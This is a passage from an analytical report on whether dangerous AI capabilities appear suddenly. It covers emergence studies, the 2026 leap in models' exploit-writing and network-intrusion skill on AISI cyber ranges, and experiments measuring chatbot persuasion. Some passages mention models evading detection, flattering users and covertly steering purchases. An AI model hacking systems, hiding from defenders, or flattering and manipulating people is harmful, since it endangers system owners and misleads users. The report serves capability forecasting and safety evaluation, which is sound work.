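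During those eight months, contestants on the first track had made training 15 times faster in 19 steps. Nearly all the improvement on the second track therefore came from first-track advances that nobody had yet applied there. This fits what Christiano's argument implies for a neglected capability, where a large overhang builds up, progress leaps when somebody finally pays attention, and small steps follow once people start competing.

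But the best achievable result probably didn't leap when the record did. If somebody had run each new program from the first track on the larger model, the second track would probably have improved gradually too. Anyone following the first track could have guessed that a large improvement was available on the second. The same may be true of a dangerous capability that depends on skills developers already compete on, if somebody knows which leaderboard to watch.

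## Training experiments: whether practice on a task removes sudden emergence

Nobody set out to neglect the speedrun's second track, and the two tracks also differed in model size. Researchers can run a cleaner test by training copies of one model with different amounts of practice on a task and checking whether practice makes sudden improvements disappear. Several have done so, mostly to settle an argument about emergence, the sudden rise of a score above chance.

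### What pass/fail scoring explains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a model's connections, scored close to zero. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

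In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates much of this sudden emergence. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two pass/fail scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. When arithmetic is scored by exact match, a steady gain on each digit becomes a steep gain on the whole sum, as with the ten-step tasks discussed earlier. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

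Small tests also make gains look more sudden. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance. Tests of older models therefore need many questions as well as partial credit.

But scoring doesn't fully explain sudden emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that counting wrong digits can mislead. A model that answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also found that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit.

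### Practice moves the starting point

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and three colleagues at Berkeley investigated whether one can forecast an ability from models that don't yet have it. They used the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved at intervals during training. They fine-tuned these models on four tasks and compared them with the same models given only a few examples in the prompt.

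On every task, fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier stage than prompted ones, and more practice examples moved the starting point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described each curve as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss, or average error in predicting text, and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, then rises with steepness A. They found that the starting point depends on the number of practice examples, D, as

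E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. To forecast when an unpractised model would manage the task, they extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They fitted it using only the 3-billion-parameter models, which were at or near chance, and checked it against the larger ones.

| Task | Error in the forecast starting point (nats) | How far ahead the method worked, in training computation |
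|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

A nat is the unit of loss. When the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the correct next piece of text about 10% more probability. Snell and colleagues counted any forecast within 0.1 nats as a success. In a trial on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, they forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed when its loss was 0.15 nats lower than that of its largest version. That meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, a forecast could be wrong about the model's size by a factor of nearly three and still count as a success. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta never trained a larger LLaMA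 2.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of practice data. For CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 nats with one random sample of practice questions and 1.557 nats with another, an error large enough to make the forecast useless. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, even the best results in the table would give only about a year's warning, and the worst would give less than six months.

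On MMLU, putting five examples in the prompt instead of none barely moved the point at which the ability first appears, but a very restricted form of fine-tuning moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. A tester who only tries different prompts could therefore miss an ability that a little training would produce. Snell and colleagues suggest that changing the model's parameters may be necessary to shift this point, though they tried only short prompts.

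However, practice didn't clearly make the improvement more gradual. The fine-tuned curves were flat and then rose, like the others, and the fitted law assigns them all the same steepness. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, this pattern remained when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so the suddenness wasn't just an effect of scoring.

### The same practice for every model

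Developers may already have given their models some of this practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

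Around that time, developers had begun reporting that they added question-and-answer material to pre-training or chose their data according to benchmark results. This lets a model practise the kind of task without seeing the test's questions, so it is different from leaking the answers. To remove the advantage of such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained every model on the same examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

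They then tried to create the gap themselves by giving copies of the older models practice. The copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When both groups were given further practice, the gap disappeared. This is strong evidence that practice can produce gaps of the observed size, although outsiders can't see exactly what the newer models trained on.

Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 beat Meta's Llama 2 at comparable amounts of computation, and Pythia, a family of research models, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families' scores rose with computation along nearly the same line. Pythia's original training material probably contained few test-like questions, so its earlier scores understated what it could learn to do.

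The older models also show what happens to emergence as practice increases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested them on MMLU at several points during fine-tuning:

| Practice examples | Training computation at which scores leave chance (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

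With 64,000 examples, models needed about 23 times less pre-training computation to rise above chance. The straight line in the last column relates the score to the logarithm of computation, so a better fit means each doubling of computation adds a more predictable amount to the score. The sharp rise remained when the researchers changed the scoring rule to the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability assigned to each option and which Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended.

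On MMLU, the models seem to have learned the multiple-choice format more than the subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran the test without listing the options together, by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scores then rose smoothly with computation, and the newer models' advantage shrank to less than a point. When they turned two other benchmarks into multiple-choice tests, newer models gained an advantage of 11 to 12 points that they had not had before.

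*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar gap within training. Models could typically use a fact to complete a sentence by step 70,000, but couldn't pick it from a list of options until step 99,000. They needed 868,000 steps to answer a negated version of the multiple-choice question. A sudden rise on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge might therefore mean only that the model had learned to take the test. GSM8K is a useful check on this explanation because it isn't multiple choice, and practice still moved the point at which models began to improve on it.

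### Luck in a single training run

What a model learns depends on chance as well as on its size and practice. Its parameters start at random values determined by a number called the seed, and two models that differ only in their seeds can learn different things. The curves so far join the results of different models without accounting for this.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model reads a sequence, then reads it again with the last item missing, and must supply that item. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned the task. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

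In each run the ability appeared abruptly, even when the researchers tracked the probability of the correct answer instead of pass or fail. They had copies of the model from every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step run, so "abruptly" means within less than 1% of the run.

The researchers traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. To copy a sequence, some heads must learn to draw on the matching place earlier in the text. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump and inserted them into a version of the model saved just before it, which recovered most of the ability. In separate experiments on artificial puzzles, steering the heads towards the correct pattern from the start made learning fast and smooth. The jumps seem to occur because a model makes little progress until its heads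 draw on the right part of the input.

Within one training run, the model often learned to solve different examples of the same task at different times. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise gradually even if the model learned to answer each question suddenly.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows how practice affects this randomness. The researchers made 80 copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies failed to give valid answers. At 10%, the copies split into a group that failed and a group that scored at or above the level of guessing. Above 20%, none failed. A model three times as large had no failures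 even at 10%. The split at 10% was also clear in the loss, so pass/fail scoring didn't cause it.

Practice raised the chance of success much as increasing model size did. If a developer could train hundreds of models of each size, the average score would rise smoothly, but a developer that trains one large model sees only one result. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes, and a model scores 80 if it learns the ability and zero if it doesn't. The expected score rises in equal steps from 8 to 72. But a developer that trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing scores jump once from zero to 80 and stay there, with the jump at any size from the second to the fifth. There is a 41% chance that the ability will appear at one size and be missing at a larger one.

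So a model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability gives limited reassurance about the next model, even one of the same size trained on the same data. But Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Failures at the copying task vanished at the two largest sizes, though most models of around 124 million parameters still couldn't work out which person in a sentence was receiving something. Much larger models may learn easy tasks reliably while luck still matters for tasks barely within their reach. *LLM360 K2* (2025) follows one model with 65 billion parameters through 120 saved copies. The model learned to answer some questions only late in training, and lost the ability to answer others before the end. That is consistent with some randomness at a larger scale, but one run isn't enough to separate the effect of the seed from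 the ordinary course of training.

A single training run may also give some warning before an ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when abilities would appear in individual runs of small models by tracking an earlier change inside the model. A rule based on training loss put the runs in order equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe's method requires a named ability with a known precursor, so it wouldn't help with an ability that nobody is looking for.

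### From practised to neglected capabilities

If practice makes a capability appear earlier, then a capability that nobody trains for should appear later. The evidence for this is good, since both sets of fine-tuning experiments found it on several tasks. The effect is also large, since the 23-fold difference on MMLU would equal a little over two years of growth if training runs grew fourfold a year. During that time, a neglected capability would have an overhang, meaning that anyone with suitable examples could produce it at once with cheap fine-tuning.

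A neglected capability is less certain to rise more steeply as well. Suppose that unpractised models start scoring above chance at 1.3 × 10²² operations and practised ones at 5.6 × 10²⁰, and that both reach the same score at 10²⁴. The unpractised models must then improve 1.7 times as much with each doubling of computation. But if the practised models stay ahead, both groups could improve at the same rate from different starting points. The straighter lines that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found don't settle this, because a line also looks straighter when fewer models remain on the flat part. Snell and colleagues' fitted law assumes equal steepness and still forecast the starting points well.

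A score that rises gradually with computation can still jump between releases if each new model uses much more computation than the last. For example, if a score climbs from chance to near its maximum over a tenfold increase in computation, and a developer's next model uses ten times as much as its last, the whole rise will appear in that one release.

A gradual increase in practice may also have a sudden effect. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even when each fact was repeated thousands of times. Above that share, learning rose sharply, whether measured by loss or by pass/fail scores. If models learn dangerous knowledge the same way, a developer that slowly adds more scientific papers to its training data could cause a jump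 in that knowledge without intending to teach it.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions on any of 12 benchmarks across thousands of leaderboard models. Developers cared about these benchmarks, so practice might explain the smoothness. But the analysis pooled many model families, which would smooth the curve even if each family jumped, provided the jumps came at different model sizes.

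Fine-tuning only imperfectly imitates commercial attention. Developers that compete on a capability work on it for years, collect new data and change their methods when a rival does better, whereas the experiments used ready-made examples and standard methods. The comparison of models from before and after November 2023 comes closer to real competition because developers chose the training, and fine-tuning reproduced the effect of that training fairly well.

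The results are harder to extend to dangerous capabilities. Sixty-four thousand worked examples of a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure may not exist, and tasks that combine many skills may respond less to fine-tuning than a school mathematics test does. Snell and colleagues raise this second problem, particularly for AI agents. Their successful forecasts also involved models of at most 13 billion parameters, and even the 70-billion-parameter models in these experiments are several years behind the frontier.

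## Software exploitation: a measured capability that leapt in 2026

Software exploitation is a test case at the frontier, because several groups were already measuring it when one model made an unusually large advance in April 2026. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner forbids. Defenders need only the first of these skills to repair software.

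### From February to June 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and developers publish their own results in safety reports. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In March, Anthropic published a statement that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos Preview, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but the company was already using a much stronger model. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common.

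*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests, the most striking of which had models write exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more.

AISI tested the model on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished it in six of ten and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).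 If the two versions were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a third of the time with ten attempts each, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer version is better.

Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other model did so in any case with the same test software. These researchers work for Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, but academics at other institutions built the benchmark and verified the scores.

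### Ninetyfold, or seven months

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber-ECI. The seven-month lead it found for Mythos Preview has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In other words, the model reached in April a level that the trend since early 2025 predicted for about November. That seems modest beside a ninetyfold rise in working exploits, but both figures describe the same model, and other tests give figures in between:

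| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 | 90-fold |
| Exploits on ExploitGym, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 | 10-fold |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | 1.4-fold |
| Known flaws reproduced on CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 1.2-fold |

The Firefox ratio is so high mainly because Opus 4.6 started near zero. If it had succeeded four times instead of twice, the increase would have been 45-fold. Even if both models had the same number of attempts, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 750, because two successes are so few. An exploit also requires a series of steps to all succeed, so a moderate gain on each step can turn almost certain failure into frequent success, as in the earlier ten-step example.

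Many of the successes may also have been repeats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a version of the Firefox test with 250 attempts, in which nearly every successful attempt used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws in all and Opus 4.6 exploited one, which is only a fourfold rise. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 181 exploits came from these 250 attempts. If they did, the success rate was 72%.

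An index avoids the problem of ratios by placing models and tests on one scale. A common method assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a new model is 6 units more able than the last one. On a hard test, that might take it from 5 units below the test's difficulty to 1 unit above, raising its score about a hundredfold, from 0.7% to 73%. On a test 6 units easier, the same gain would raise the score from 73% to 99.9%. If ability had been growing by 0.6 units a month, the gain would equal ten months of progress. If the previous record were three months old, the jump would be the remaining seven months.

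Seven months is still a large lead in this field. At AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, it would mean cyber tasks 2.8 times as long as expected. The ends of Epoch AI's interval correspond to 1.6 and 6.8 times. The interval is so wide partly because the trend was only about 15 months old.

AISI could not measure the lead on its own tasks because they had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. AISI concluded that both models were well above its earlier trend, but it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

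Part of the jump also came between two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that an early version was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead of the trend (90% interval 1 to 5). The version that went to Glasswing partners in April was much better. Regular tests during training might therefore have shown two or more smaller steps instead of the single jump the public saw.

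### Finding flaws

The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of free use, so participants were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

There is some evidence that they could have. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program. The developers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer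 saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, so more spending can't explain the difference between the models' results. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and the newer Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. At the highest level, which means complete control of the program, the count rose from zero to ten. Without results from a longer series of older models, we can't tell whether the increase in crashes at the two lowest levels was faster than usual.

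The contrast between finding flaws and exploiting them fits the prediction that skills with many steps will show larger leaps in overall success. A defender can run hundreds of copies of a model on different parts of a program, and only one has to notice the flaw, whereas an exploit fails if any necessary part fails. But the contrast also fits Christiano's claim about neglected abilities, because ordinary customers want help finding and fixing flaws and have little use for working attacks. The two explanations are hard to separate here because exploitation is both the more neglected skill and the one with more steps.

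### How "untrained" was it?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the leap was a side effect of those improvements.

General progress at Anthropic did accelerate. The company combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a general index, which recently rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the researchers divided the two periods. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by its human researchers, but has not described those advances publicly. An advance that made the model better at most things would probably help with exploits too.

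Results on ordinary software tasks suggest that cyber skills rose more than other skills. In AISI's analysis of METR's data, the length of the software tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.2 months excluding Mythos Preview and every 4 months including it. A single model can have only a limited effect on such an estimate, but a shift this small suggests that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of the trend in software engineering, where developers compete hard, while on the Cyber-ECI it was seven months ahead of the trend.

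The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. This is plausible because a program can check automatically whether an attack has worked, which makes attacks easy to reward, and open-source software offers an almost unlimited supply of targets. Anthropic had already built training environments for coding agents, and its safety researchers had built tests of cyber skills that could be converted into training tasks with little extra work. The gains also fit this explanation, since they were largest in cyber skills, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. More pre-training usually improves everything a little, whereas a large gain in one skill has usually come from training aimed at it, as happened with competition mathematics.

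This evidence is circumstantial, and it conflicts with the natural reading of Anthropic's statement. A developer that sells coding agents has good reason to teach them about security, and the word "explicitly" is compatible with training on tasks in which the model had to find and repair flaws. It is less clear that Anthropic rewarded successful attacks. A spike in exploitation could also come from a broad improvement in ability, if many steps have to go right before an attack succeeds. The *System Card*'s general description of the training data and process neither mentions cyber tasks nor rules them out.

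Anthropic could settle most of it by publishing which reinforcement learning tasks involved security and what the model had to do to earn a reward. Failing that, experiments could help:

- Researchers could train two copies of a smaller model, one with security tasks and one without. If both learned to write exploits equally well, spillover would be enough to explain the leap.
- They could give Opus 4.6 a modest amount of cyber training. If it nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, the capability had been an overhang.
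- They could test both models on debugging tasks as long as an exploit but unrelated to security. Equal gains there would support Anthropic's account.

The speed of imitation is a weaker test. If the main ingredient was a set of training tasks, rivals with smaller models should be able to copy the result quickly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. That is quick, but open models might have caught up just as fast through general progress.

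Outsiders can easily mistake a trained skill for an untrained one, as an example from chess shows. In September 2023, users discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a given text, played chess about as well as a good club player. OpenAI's chat models played much worse, and the company had not advertised the skill, so it looked like a by-product of learning to predict text. That December, OpenAI researchers mentioned in a paper on supervising AI systems that GPT-4's pre-training data had included chess games, all between players rated 1,800 or higher.

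The disclosure covers GPT-4 and doesn't mention GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI may well have used the same games for both models. The choice of strong players shows that somebody thought about chess when preparing the data. Yet OpenAI could have truthfully said that it never explicitly trained a model to play chess, which is a reason to read Anthropic's similar wording narrowly.

The cause of the leap matters for forecasting. If it was a spillover, general benchmarks and partial scores on long cyber tasks could have given some warning. If targeted training caused it, the warning sign would have been a decision inside the company, which no public score would have revealed in advance. The leap would then resemble the one on the neglected track of the NanoGPT speedrun.

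### When companies began to compete

By September 2026, cyber skill had become a selling point. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra listed cybersecurity among the fields in which the model led, and advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench alongside its mathematics results. Competition was restricted because only approved users could access the model's most advanced cyber abilities, but the score brought publicity regardless of who had access.

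The first steps after April were small. GPT-5.5 did not match the April version of Mythos Preview, so it didn't raise the frontier. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than its predecessor. The score on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete an attack from start to finish, rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. In Anthropic's crash test, the share of runs that caused a crash rose from 76.7% to 80%.

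GPT-6 Astra was a larger advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Its perfect score on ExploitBench probably exaggerates the improvement. The benchmark uses known flaws, and OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The model scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog. The lower score may only mean that the newer flaws are harder, but the 100% can't be taken as a measure of how much the best models had improved.

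AISI's December results looked like the biggest leap of all. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

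The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than planned. Some standard Windows protections were also off (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). These conditions make the result less informative about real companies, but they matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if it had the same advantages.

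Going from no successes to nothing but successes still doesn't show how large the step was, because Zero Energy has a single pass/fail goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on much shorter tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

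The older model was already good at most of these, and on one type the newer model hardly improved. A modest gain in reliability on separate tasks could turn failure on a long attack into regular success. But two scores reached the maximum, so the real gain could be larger than the table shows. Irregular, a security testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so success on Zero Energy doesn't extend to every well-defended system.

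GPT-6.2 Astra had little room to improve on its predecessor's success rate, but the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 to $168, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Cost is a better measure of progress on this range because it can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%.

There is no good evidence so far that competition has made the steps smaller. Mythos 5 fits the prediction that it would, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to. A handful of releases over eight months is too few to establish a pattern, and some of the work on these models must have begun before Mythos Preview drew attention to cyber skill. OpenAI had also been preparing for this kind of progress since at least February, when it first released a model it treated as having "High" cyber capability.

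Safety precautions may work against the smoothing effect. Competition pushes developers to release models sooner, but a developer also has reason to hold back a model with a dangerous capability until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks for this reason, and Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public. If a company keeps improving a model while it waits, outsiders will eventually see a larger jump in capability.

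## Persuasion: a capability measured by academics while developers compete on other things

Cyber skill became a selling point within months, but no headline benchmark measures how well a chatbot changes people's minds. Researchers at universities and at AISI have still measured persuasion repeatedly since 2024, in experiments that randomly assign people to a persuasive AI or a neutral alternative. Persuasion is therefore close to the fairest test of Christiano's claim, provided developers don't train for it either.

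Persuasion is an imperfect test, because developers train models to please users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a 2026 research agenda, reports that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer them. Agreeing with people is nearly the opposite of changing their minds, so this training might make a model less persuasive. But users probably also reward thorough answers with many facts, and such answers are persuasive.

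Companies can also make money from persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books. A developer that earned money from these sales would have a direct reason to train for persuasion. For now, persuasion seems to get some indirect training and very little open competition.

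### Size and post-training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They showed these to some of 25,982 people and asked everyone how far they agreed with the position, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect, compared with people who read nothing, was roughly

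effect in points = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Increasing a model's size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds 2.9 points, and adding the next 2.9 takes another 630 billion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the best models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, or than human researchers writing on the same issues. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models already did both perfectly, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected further increases in size to soon stop helping.

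They were careful to limit this forecast to fixed messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Part of the apparent limit had come from the format of the test, so this is a case of late elicitation.

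The same experiments compared the benefits of size with those of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
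| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, then used it to pick replies. This raised the opinion change produced by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much computation. Someone with a modest budget could therefore gain as much persuasiveness from targeted training as from a far larger model.

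The overhang was still fairly small. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Stronger methods might achieve more, since the researchers only selected among replies and didn't train the model with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder for persuasion than for hacking, because checking whether an argument worked requires a person or a model that imitates one imperfectly.

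The largest gain in the table, 3.5 points, came from an ordinary product update to GPT-4o. If training runs grow fourfold a year, size alone would add just under 1 point a year, so the gain would equal 3.7 years of progress. The two versions of GPT-4o were less than eight months apart, which makes the update a jump of about three years by AI Impacts' method. That figure is too high, because the assumed trend leaves out earlier improvements in post-training, which nobody had measured. But a forecaster who followed only model size would still have missed the main source of progress. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger, were less persuasive than the updated GPT-4o.

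Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. The newer version also made far more inaccurate claims, so OpenAI may have made the model more forthcoming without considering persuasion. If so, the increase in persuasiveness was a side effect, and a large one for this metric.

### Debate champions and canvassers

By 2026, researchers had begun to compare AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The first three covered British political issues. The 56 debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to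 £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

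The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

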